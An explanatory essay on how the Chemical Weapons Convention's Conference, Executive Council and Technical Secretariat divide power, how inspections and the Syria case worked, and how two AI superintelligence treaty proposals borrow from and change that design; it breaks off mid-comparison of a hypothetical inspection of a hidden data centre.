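# The Chemical Weapons Organisation's Executive Council and Technical Secretariat as a Model for an AI Treaty Body

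## How does the chemical weapons treaty divide power among its three organs?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and obliges states to destroy their stocks under international inspection. Every state that joins (a State Party) automatically becomes a member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty from The Hague. The OPCW had 193 members in March 2026, according to Morocco World News' *Chemical Weapons Prevention* (2026). It has three organs: a Conference of all the members, an Executive Council of 41 of them, and a Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff, which includes the inspectors. This design, which draws partly on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), has recently attracted people who want a treaty on artificial intelligence. A draft treaty against artificial superintelligence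 (AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks), published in 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, copies the three organs and their names. A later draft, also by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drops much of the structure.

Under Article I of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, each State Party undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it owns along with the plants that made them. Article II defines a toxic chemical, or a precursor (an ingredient for making one), as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. Phosgene is therefore lawful at a plastics factory but a weapon in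 an artillery shell. Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised the negotiators and then spent 13 years at the Secretariat, explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that this "General Purpose Criterion" keeps the ban current because it covers chemicals that nobody has yet synthesised. Inspectors cannot check intentions at every chemical works, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what the Secretariat routinely inspects. Schedule 1 holds agents such as sarin and VX and their closest precursors, which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 holds chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene. The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so a poison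 that appears on none of them is still illegal as a weapon.

### The Conference

*Article VIII*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, makes the Conference the principal organ. The Conference meets once a year unless it decides otherwise, and each member has one vote, regardless of its size or share of the budget. A member that owes two full years of dues loses its vote unless the Conference accepts that it could not pay for reasons beyond its control. The Conference adopts the budget, elects the Council, appoints the head of the Secretariat, and may issue guidelines to both.

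Members should decide matters of substance by consensus. If they cannot agree when an issue comes up, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours, tries to broker an agreement, and reports back before that period ends. If there is still no consensus, the decision requires two thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is a majority of the membership, 97 of 193 states, so if only 97 came and all of them voted, 65 could carry a decision. The only protection the delay gives a minority is a day to bargain. Questions of procedure need only a simple majority, but a dispute about whether a question is procedural is itself treated as a matter of substance, so a bare majority cannot avoid the two-thirds rule by calling a question procedural.

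### The Executive Council

The Conference elects the Council's members to two-year terms. Article VIII divides the 41 seats among regional groups and, within most groups, reserves some "as a rule" for the states with the most significant chemical industries.

| Regional group | Seats | Normally for states with large chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
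| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Asia or Latin America and the Caribbean, in turn | 1 | none |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

No state has a permanent seat or a veto on the OPCW's Executive Council. A region may propose candidates, but if it has more candidates than seats, all member states vote to choose among them. Russia, which has a permanent seat and a veto on the UN Security Council, failed for the third time in a row to win a seat, this time for the 2026–2028 term, according to Ukraine's foreign minister in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026-2028*. Ukraine, Slovakia and Slovenia won seats. Slovenia received 122 votes at the Conference of November 2025, the most of any Eastern European candidate, and took its seat on 12 May 2026, according to GOV.SI's *Slovenia elected to the Organisation for the Prohibition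 of Chemical Weapons Executive* (2026).

The Council supervises the Secretariat, submits the draft budget to the Conference, approves the agreements that govern inspections at particular sites, and handles suspected violations. Each of its 41 members has one vote, and the required majorities are fractions of the full membership, including absent members. A decision of substance needs two thirds, or 28 votes, and a procedural decision needs a simple majority, or 21. Abstaining or staying away therefore has the same effect as voting no, and 14 members who do any of these can block a decision of substance.

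The seat numbers determine which groups can pass or block a decision, though the article doesn't spell this out. Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean, with the rotating seat, hold 26 seats between them, two short of the number needed to pass a decision. The two European groups (the Western one includes states outside Europe) hold 15, enough to block any decision but not to pass one. The 16 industrial states could also block a decision if they voted as one. According to the OPCW, the Council holds three regular sessions a year and has generally worked by consensus, so it has mostly avoided testing these alignments. But the seat numbers still shape the bargaining, because members know what would happen if consensus failed.

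### The Technical Secretariat

A Director-General heads the Secretariat. The Conference appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation for a four-year term, which it may renew once. The OPCW named Sabrina Dallafior as its fifth Director-General, with a term starting in July 2026. The inspectorate is a unit of the Secretariat under the Director-General's supervision, so the inspectors answer to one official, who answers to the Conference and the Council.

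The Director-General, the inspectors and the other staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and the States Parties promise not to try to influence them. Governments do keep one power over personnel. The Secretariat sends every State Party a list of proposed inspectors, and the state has 30 days to refuse any of them for work on its territory. It need not give a reason. It can also object to an inspector later, but once notified of an inspection, it may not try to remove anyone from that team.

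A Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts advises the Director-General, who passes its advice to the other organs and to member states. The Director-General appoints the experts after consulting the States Parties, and they serve as individuals. The whole organisation also has a duty of confidentiality. It may request only the information it needs, must inspect in the least intrusive way that achieves its aims on time, and must take every precaution to protect what it learns about civil and military sites.

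### A routine inspection

Suppose a factory uses thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas that is on Schedule 2. If the site produced, processed or consumed more than one tonne of it in any of the past three calendar years, or expects to in the next, the government must declare the site to the Secretariat, giving its location and owner, the quantities and their purposes. The government reports past activity within 90 days after the end of each year and planned activity at least 60 days before the next one begins. Above ten tonnes, the Secretariat may also inspect the site. It chooses which sites to inspect and when, without a vote in the Council. It must weigh each site's risk and keep the timing unpredictable, and it may visit a given site at most twice a year.

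The government receives at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches the plant. Site staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours, and the inspection itself can last 96 hours. The inspectors check that the site makes no Schedule 1 chemicals, that its activity matches its declaration, and that nobody has diverted the declared chemical to prohibited purposes. They examine reaction vessels, feed lines and waste handling, read the records, and interview staff with a government representative present. Site staff normally take the samples and photographs at the inspectors' request, while the inspectors watch.

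Within 24 hours of finishing an inspection, the team hands over its preliminary findings in writing. It completes a factual report within ten days, and the government may attach comments. The report and any comments reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. The report stays confidential. The Director-General asks the state to clear up any uncertainties in it. If they remain, or if the facts suggest a breach, the Director-General must inform the Council without delay. Most inspections presumably end without the Council being informed in this way, and its only role in them is general supervision.

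The regime is stricter for Schedule 1 and looser for Schedule 3. A State Party may keep one small facility for Schedule 1 chemicals, holding no more than a tonne in total, and a few even smaller ones, all subject to systematic inspection and monitoring by on-site instruments. (Laboratories that make under 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt.) For Schedule 3, a state must declare a site once it produces 30 tonnes of a chemical a year, and the Secretariat may inspect it once it produces 200. The Secretariat chooses sites by weighted lottery, gives the government five days' notice and inspects for one day. Each year, a state can receive at most 20 inspections of Schedule 3 sites and large organic chemical plants outside the schedules combined, or three plus 5 per cent of the number of such sites it has declared, if that is lower. A state with 100 such sites can therefore receive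 at most eight a year. Trapp compares the method to risk assessment with statistically meaningful spot checks, in contrast to the strict accounting of materials in nuclear inspections.

### A challenge inspection

Routine inspections of industry cover only declared sites. If a State Party has suspicions about anywhere else, it can demand a challenge inspection at any location on another's territory, declared or not. No challenge inspection has ever taken place, so the procedure described here is the one written in *Article IX* and in Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, both on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. States can revise much of the annexes by a simplified procedure, but changing Part X takes a full amendment, which a single negative vote defeats.

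A government worried about another's compliance can, but need not, first ask for an explanation, directly or through the Council. The other government has ten days to answer. A request for an inspection goes to the Council and the Director-General at the same time, and it must identify the site, the provisions at issue and the grounds for concern. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour, checks that it is complete, and starts preparing for the inspection. Article IX does not allow the Director-General to refuse a complete request because the evidence seems weak.

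The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the treaty. Stopping it takes three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members do not vote to stop it. The requesting and inspected states may not take part in this vote. If both sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote, but on a literal reading of "all its members" the threshold stays at 31, so nine members are enough to let the inspection proceed. Most bodies of this kind would have to approve an inspection before it could start, whereas this one goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it.

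The inspected state learns of the request, and of the exact site, at least 12 hours before the team arrives at its point of entry. If it rejects the perimeter that the requesting state has drawn, it has 24 hours from the team's arrival to propose another, which must enclose the whole of the first. It must bring the team to one perimeter or the other within 36 hours of arrival. If the perimeter is still in dispute, negotiations may continue for up to 72 hours more, after which the inspected state's proposal stands. Access inside the requested perimeter must begin no later than 108 hours after the team's arrival. With the shortest permitted notice, a government that used up every deadline would have five days between learning of the request and giving that access. For most declared sites, the limits are much shorter, at 24 hours to reach the perimeter and three hours for the briefing.

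Five days is long enough to clear out a laboratory, so Part X provides for monitoring of the site's exits. Within 12 hours of the inspection team's arrival in the country, the government must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. They can film the traffic, check departing vehicles, and take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may not search personal cars or people leaving the site. This exemption matters little for tonnes of nerve agent, but it could allow someone to carry out a notebook or a small flask.

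Inside the site, inspections follow managed access, which lets the inspected state protect unrelated secrets while inspectors check compliance. The state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or restrict chemical analysis to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that a sample does not reveal a commercial recipe. It may ask inspectors to choose a proportion of the buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to a given area. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspicion, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use managed access to conceal a breach. The team must still negotiate how much access is enough with a state that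 may well have something to hide, and it has only 84 hours on the site unless that state agrees to more. The inspectors' main recourse is their report, which must assess how much access and cooperation they received.

The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection's end and can ask the Secretariat not to circulate unrelated confidential material. The final report is due within 30 days and goes to every State Party. The Council then considers whether anyone has violated the treaty, whether the request fell within the treaty's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. A state that abused this right may have to pay some of the cost. Both states may take part in this review, and Article IX does not repeat the rule that excluded them from the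 earlier vote.

A finding of violation is an ordinary decision of substance and needs 28 votes, which makes it much harder to obtain than the facts from a challenge inspection. An inspection goes ahead even if 30 members of the Council object, but once the report is in, 14 members can prevent a finding by withholding their votes.

### Who judges, and who acts

The Secretariat finds facts, the Council judges compliance, and the Conference or the United Nations acts on violations. Trapp describes a similar process and, drawing on the lawyer Thilo Marauhn, adds that the inspectors and the Director-General must relate their findings to the particular suspicion without prejudging the Council's conclusion.

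Trapp calls the treaty "relatively vague" on who determines whether a state has complied. Some negotiators insisted that each State Party should judge for itself, while others expected the Council to do it. Trapp infers that the Council has this authority because the voting rules let it decide by majority without first exhausting the search for consensus, and because Article IX requires it to address whether a violation has occurred. The inference seems sound, but a government can still read the same report and reach its own conclusion.

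The Council's powers after a finding are modest. It can ask the state to put matters right by a set date, inform the other members, and make recommendations to the Conference. Article XII gives the heavier measures to the Conference. If a state ignores the Council's request, the Conference may, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend that state's rights and privileges until it complies. Where a violation could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures to the members. These do not include force, which Trapp notes remains the prerogative of the UN Security Council. In particularly grave cases the Conference takes the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly, and the Executive Council can go to both directly if the case is also urgent. Five states can veto action in the Security Council, although the OPCW's own rules give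 no state a veto.

Under Article VIII, the Conference cannot expel a State Party. The most it can do on its own is suspend a member's rights. Syria was the first member suspended, losing its vote in 2021 over its repeated use of toxic gas. After the Assad government fell, the Conference asked the Council to assess the conditions for restoring Syria's rights, and the Council restored its vote in 2026 (Newsday, 2026).

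## How well have the Council and the Secretariat worked since 1997?

The OPCW's clearest success is the destruction of declared stockpiles. Member states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The Secretariat has been able to confirm that all of it is gone since July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its share, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Stockpiles suit strict verification. Trapp treats them as an exception to the spot checks that chemistry otherwise requires, because inspectors can count munitions and watch their destruction. The governments involved had also admitted what they owned and agreed to give it up.

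Japan is still recovering old chemical weapons that its forces abandoned in China, and by the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of 174,417 declared items, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

Destroying the main stockpiles took eleven years longer than the treaty allows. The Convention gave owners ten years, extendable to fifteen, so the last deadline fell in April 2012. The United States, Russia and Libya all missed it. Uzumcu (2024), Director-General at the time, describes how the members negotiated a settlement. In December 2011 the Conference decided, with only Iran voting against, that destruction could continue as long as the late states set completion dates and reported on their progress. Russia finished in 2017. Leniency did little harm in this case, since the owners were open about the delay and inspectors were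 watching the work.

The OPCW treated lesser failings in the same way. Trapp reports that almost a third of initial declarations were still missing at the end of 1999, and the United States was late with its industry declaration. The members called such lapses "implementation deficiencies" to avoid the political charge of non-compliance, and Secretariat staff toured capitals, sometimes collecting declarations on the spot. An action plan in 2003 gave governments two years to pass the necessary laws, which was not enough time. By November 2025, 131 of the 193 members had comprehensive legislation. This patient approach suits governments that lack lawyers or money, but it does little about deliberate lying.

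The Secretariat now runs a steady programme of routine industry inspections. In 2025 it carried out 200 inspections in 39 countries: 11 at Schedule 1 sites, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at other chemical plants. It planned to take and analyse samples during only six of them. It had cut the programme during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it scheduled 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which would restore the pre-pandemic target. In March 2026 Fernando Arias, then Director-General, warned that travel costs and insecurity might prevent the Secretariat from reaching even the 2026 figure.

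### The unused challenge inspection

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, and the procedure itself may partly explain why. Stating the grounds for a request may expose an intelligence source. The accused state has time to remove evidence from the site, and if the inspectors find nothing, it gains a report in its favour while the accuser risks being accused of abusing the procedure. The accused state can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own laboratories.

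Governments have preferred gentler methods. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania, supported by Guinea-Bissau, used Article IX to ask Sudan, through the Council, about alleged chemical weapons use in its civil war. The request began a dialogue between the governments, and no inspectors went to Sudan.

Syria was the obvious place for a challenge inspection, and the United States accused its government for years of hiding weapons. The United States probably never requested a challenge inspection because it would have gained little. The Council's special decision on Syria in 2013 already let any State Party name a suspected site for inspection, provided the Director-General judged that a visit was warranted. The inspectors struggled to know where to look, and they were working in a war zone under a government that was deceiving them. A formal challenge would have solved neither problem, and it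 might have given President Bashar al-Assad a clean report if the inspectors had found the site empty.

An unused power can still deter, so the lack of requests does not prove that the procedure is worthless, although it did not deter Assad.

### Syria

Syria joined the Convention on 14 September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, under a plan that the United States and Russia had negotiated. The Executive Council adopted a destruction timetable on 27 September, and the UN Security Council backed it the same day. OPCW Director-General Ahmet Uzumcu wanted the OPCW to lead the operation with UN support, while UN officials wanted the reverse. They settled on a joint mission whose coordinator reported to both organisations. More than thirty countries and the European Union contributed to the mission's fund. The mission removed the declared chemicals from Syria in 2014, and other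 states destroyed them. The Secretariat also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

But the declaration was incomplete. From 2014 the Secretariat identified 26 gaps and inconsistencies, and had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 concerned large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared or that inspectors had been unable to verify. Meanwhile, the Syrian air force kept dropping chemical weapons. In one attack, on 1 October 2016, a helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people.

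At first, a joint panel of the OPCW and the UN investigated who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. When it blamed Syrian forces, consensus in the Executive Council broke down. In November 2016 the Council condemned Syria by 28 votes to 4, with 9 abstentions; 28 was the minimum needed to pass the decision. A year later Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, used its Security Council veto to end the panel's mandate. Trapp judges that the OPCW's methods for managing compliance had worked well until the attacks in Syria, which, together with the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, polarised its political organs.

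Western governments then took the matter to the Conference, where abstentions do not count against a proposal. At a special session on 27 June 2018, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The 82 were fewer than half of the member states but well over two thirds of those voting.

Russia objected that the Convention lets inspectors establish whether someone used a chemical weapon, but not who did. It argued that only the Security Council could assign responsibility, and that giving the Secretariat a new function required a formal amendment, which Russia could have blocked by voting against it. The decision's supporters replied that the Conference has broad authority to oversee the treaty and review compliance. They could also point to the Convention's rules on alleged use. Under these rules, in Trapp's summary, investigators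 check whether an attack took place and "if possible" where the weapons came from. The 2018 decision follows that language closely, directing the Secretariat to identify perpetrators by reporting information on the weapons' origin. The new team cannot punish anyone, and it sends its reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General.

The supporters' argument is stronger, though Russia's has some merit. Naming the unit that dropped a chemical goes further than tracing the chemical to a stockpile. The team's report on Kafr Zeita, published in January 2026, more than nine years after the attack, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the helicopter was under the control of the Syrian air force's Tiger Forces. Assad's government never let the team into Syria, and the team first visited in February 2025, after his fall.

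The Council acted on the team's first findings in July 2020, by 29 votes to 3 with 9 abstentions. It gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, disclose the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017 and resolve the gaps in its declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15. The procedure ran as the drafters intended, from findings of fact to a deadline and then a penalty, but the penalty was too light to change Assad's behaviour.

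Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites connected with its weapons programme, and the Secretariat now had information pointing to more than 100 others. Former weapons experts gave interviews, and officials handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents. Evidence could still disappear before inspectors reached it. In August 2025 the experts told the Secretariat about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, but security problems delayed a visit until January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

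In May 2026 inspectors working with the Syrian authorities found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several sites in the north and centre of the country. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that Dallafior told the Conference in November that the Secretariat had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. The finds showed that the Secretariat's analysts had been right to insist for more than a decade that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but also that their doubts had achieved little without a cooperative government.

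Syria regained its rights before it had met the original conditions. The 2021 decision required it to complete every measure the Council had demanded, and by late May 2026 it had completed none. But the Conference had decided in November 2025 to let the Council restore Syria's rights in light of "any progress made". The Council did so on 9 July, when it adopted a Qatari draft co-sponsored by 66 states, according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). This was a sensible way to deal with a government trying to clean up its predecessor's weapons, and it confirmed that the members treat compliance as a political judgement.

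Voting spread to issues other than Syria. Quinn records in *OPCW* that the 2021 Conference settled a budget question by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions. In November 2025 the Chinese diplomat Wang Daxue complained that members now called for votes by default, according to China Daily (2025). That autumn, however, the Council still agreed without a vote on both a draft budget for 2026–2027 and its nominee for Director-General.

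### How independent is the Secretariat?

The Convention forbids governments to influence the Secretariat's staff, but in 2002 the members removed its first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, the year after he began a second term. The United States accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason for the US opposition was his effort to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the US government was building a case for war.

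In March 2002 an American motion of no confidence in the Director-General, José Bustani, failed in the Executive Council. It won 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, but needed 28. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, which dismissed Bustani in April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions had helped defeat the motion in the Council, but the Conference's voting rules did not count them, so the votes of about a third of the membership were enough to remove him. The administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies, ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back.

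Later Directors-General still reported findings that angered powerful members, as the Syrian investigations show, so the affair did not make the Secretariat wholly timid. But the Secretariat cannot choose its own investigations. In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of poisoning with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. Arias confirmed that using the toxin this way would count as using a chemical weapon, and left the next step to the member states. In March, he told the Council that the Secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative" over Sudan, and that identifying perpetrators outside Syria would need a new decision in each case.

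Funding gives governments a less visible form of influence. Most members pay their dues late, and in October 2025 the Secretariat used up its reserve, which covers at most about five weeks of work. Members had also kept most of the costs of the Syrian operation out of the regular budget, so the operation depended on voluntary contributions.

In October 2026, Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, described reported US limits on funding for two nonproliferation bodies that the State Department credits with advancing US security. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, wrote that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Within a month, Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its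 €83 million annual budget, largely because of the United States, and might have to pause its destruction work in Syria. That shortfall equals three months of spending, far more than even a full reserve could cover.

A large contributor can halt the inspectors' work by withholding money, even if it is not trying to influence anyone. Withholding money requires neither a campaign nor a two-thirds vote, both of which were needed to remove Bustani. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Washington meant to influence a particular investigation.

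### The position in November 2026

Dallafior opened her first annual Conference as Director-General on 23 November by discussing the budget. About €20 million in dues for 2026 remained unpaid, and she had ordered every branch of the Secretariat to suspend operational activities from 1 December while it assessed its situation and revised its plans for 2027, according to RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026). Those plans include returning to 241 industry inspections.

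The shortage comes as accusations multiply. By March 2026, the Secretariat had received no request on Sudan that it considered well enough substantiated to act on, and the matter rested with the governments concerned and the Council. It had made three technical visits to Ukraine at the government's request. Laboratories found CS, a tear gas, in samples that Ukrainian investigators had collected along the front line. The Convention allows police to use CS but bans it as a method of warfare. Through the visits, the Secretariat could identify the chemical and confirm that the samples had been handled properly, but Ukraine had not asked it to establish who used the gas.

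Russia makes accusations of its own and requested a technical visit in July 2025, but eight months later it was still discussing the terms with the Secretariat. The members have not created a team to identify perpetrators in Ukraine like the one for Syria, and the Secretariat would need money to send one if they did.

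## Which AI treaty proposals copy this structure, and what do they change?

The AI proposal closest to the OPCW is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on its website. The treaty would ban artificial superintelligence, require monitoring of large clusters of AI chips, and set up an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to run the system. The drafters write that they are not policymakers or experts in international law and offer the text as an illustration. In their notes, they credit the OPCW for the agency's three organs and the organs' names.

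### The International Superintelligence Agency

Article III of the draft sets up a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The Conference meets at least once a year, with one vote for each state. It sets overall policy, adopts the budget, elects most of the Council, and revises the treaty's annexes when the Council recommends it. The article doesn't specify what majority the Conference needs. Unlike the OPCW's Conference, the ISIA's Conference has no part in choosing the Director-General. The ISIA's Council appoints the Director-General by a two-thirds vote and can dismiss them by the same margin, which would take ten votes. Removing José Bustani as head of the OPCW took a special session of the whole membership.

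The Council has 15 seats. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the permanent members of the UN Security Council, hold one each. The Conference fills the other ten for two-year terms, five each year, with a fair spread among regions. The permanent members have no veto, so the ten elected states could outvote all five of them on any question, even the dismissal of the Director-General. If the Council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, most decisions need only a simple majority of the members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes can carry an ordinary decision if only ten members attend and all vote. The OPCW's Executive Council always needs 28 of its 41 votes for a decision of substance.

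The proposed Secretariat would start with seven divisions: chip tracking and manufacturing, chip use, research controls, information consolidation, technical reviews, administration and finance, and legal compliance. The Director-General could add or close divisions. Governments would have to report mid-sized training runs in advance. Besides carrying out inspections, the agency could refuse these runs or order a pause. The OPCW's Secretariat has no authority over which chemical plants may operate.

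Where delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can also immediately change the limits on training computation, the size at which a cluster of chips comes under monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after 30 days unless a majority of the Council approves it. The article leaves open whether the Director-General could reissue a lapsed change. The drafters argue that experts can act quickly and may not trust diplomats with technical questions, but they concede that world leaders may hesitate to delegate so much. The OPCW's Director-General has no equivalent power, since only the member states can amend the schedules of chemicals.

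### How much of this comes from the OPCW?

Less of the design comes from the OPCW than the names suggest. The drafters say they based the Council's composition and voting rules on the IAEA's Board of Governors, which they mistakenly call the "NPT's Board of Governors" (the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no board). The IAEA's Board has 35 members. The outgoing Board designates 13, chiefly for their nuclear technology, and the general membership elects the other 22, half of them each year. The ISIA's yearly elections follow that pattern.

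The ISIA draft departs from this structure in its permanent seats. The IAEA favours states with advanced nuclear technology and the OPCW favours states with large chemical industries, but the ISIA draft gives permanent seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The drafters argue that these were also the five original nuclear-weapon states, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have failed without them. The argument applies poorly to AI. TSMC, which makes most AI chips, is Taiwanese, and ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines TSMC uses, is Dutch. The Netherlands would have to win an elected seat. Taiwan could not be an ordinary party, so the drafters suggest a side arrangement like the one under which the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants.

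Some details do suggest that the drafters borrowed from the OPCW, although they don't say so. The 24-hour search for consensus matches the procedure of the OPCW's Conference, except that the proposal then requires a simple majority instead of two thirds. The OPCW also limits its Director-General to two four-year terms.

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention drew on the IAEA. *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the IAEA*, by Dorn and Rolya, compared the two organisations in 1993, before the OPCW opened. Each had a body of all the members, a governing body with regional seats and a preference for states with developed industries, and a secretariat of inspectors under a Director-General. The Stimson Center's *Administering the Chemical Weapons Convention* also records that many observers took the IAEA as the model, although the two missions differed in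 size and nature. For a designer of AI treaties, the most useful difference is in how the two organisations reach suspicious sites. The IAEA's Director General may determine that a special inspection is needed, whereas any member state of the Convention can demand a challenge inspection.

Apart from the names, the main thing the ISIA takes from the OPCW is its procedure for suspected violations. The draft keeps the Convention's sequence of a request for clarification followed by a challenge inspection, but cuts the time for an answer from ten days to five. It also gives its Council much more power than the OPCW's, which can do little more than ask for a remedy and refer the matter to a higher body. By a simple majority, the ISIA's Council could find a violation, order a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which may include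 sabotage and military strikes.

### The coalition of the United States and China

The ISIA's drafters recognised that governments might refuse to give an international organisation so much authority and might doubt its independence from its strongest members. They mentioned an alternative, a narrow agreement between the United States and China with looser arrangements for checking compliance. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed that alternative in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It keeps much of the ISIA draft's wording but changes the institutions.

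The agreement has two organs, an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the Director-General and approves challenge inspections, always by consensus, and either member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. The two members may invite other states to join a debate and see sensitive information, but not to vote. No Conference elects or supervises the Council, though other parties get a review conference every three years, according to the *Summary*.

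The Technical Body has the same seven divisions as the ISIA's Secretariat. Its Director-General also has the same 30-day emergency powers, except that changes made under them last beyond 30 days only if both Council members accept them. Unlike the Secretariat, the Technical Body leaves much of the checking to national inspectors, while it sets standards, receives declarations and coordinates the work. For example, a mid-sized training run in any member state needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Each of the two countries also runs its own verification effort using its intelligence services, and the Technical Body must give both countries everything it receives.

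Scher and colleagues concentrate power in the two countries because they host most of the leading AI development, no agreement could succeed without them, and a council of two can change the rules faster than a large one. Neither country trusts the other, so each will want to judge compliance for itself. The agreement lets them do this while giving up as little autonomy as possible, like the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow that the paper cites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would cede the American lead in AI, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could abuse the controls for authoritarian ends. They expect other countries to join once they understand the danger, with sanctions available for those that hold out.

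That last expectation seems optimistic. A country such as India or France would have to open its data centres to American and Chinese inspectors without a vote on the rules those inspectors enforce. Scher and colleagues allow for a larger Council, but every new member would also have a veto. The finances are fragile too, because only Council members pay assessed dues. If either of the first two members refused to pay, it would probably hurt the Technical Body more than American arrears have hurt the OPCW.

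| | OPCW | IAEA | ISIA draft | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of all members | Conference | General Conference | Conference | Review conference every three years |
| Council | 41 elected | 13 designated, 22 elected | 5 permanent, 10 elected | United States and China at first |
| Decisions of substance | Two thirds of all members | Simple majority or two thirds, by subject | Usually a simple majority | Consensus |
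| Director-General | Conference appoints on Council's advice | Board appoints, General Conference approves | Council appoints | Council appoints |
| Inspecting a suspicious site | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 object | Director General may determine the need | 8 of 15 must approve | Every Council member must approve |

### A hidden data centre

Suppose the United States suspects that China is running a large data centre in an undeclared building, and both countries sit on the council in charge. (Reversing the countries changes nothing.)

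Under the Convention's rules, the inspection would go ahead unless 31 of the 41 Council members voted to stop it. China and the United States would both be barred from voting, so if nine of the other 39 members withheld their votes, China could not lawfully keep the inspectors out.

Under Article X of the ISIA draft, a majority of the Council, or 8 of 15 members, must vote in favour. The draft's rules on the Council and on inspections don't require a suspected state to abstain, so China could vote against. Besides its own vote, the United States would need the votes of seven of the 13 uninvolved states, which is more than half, compared with less than a quarter at the OPCW. Every absence or abstention would now help China.

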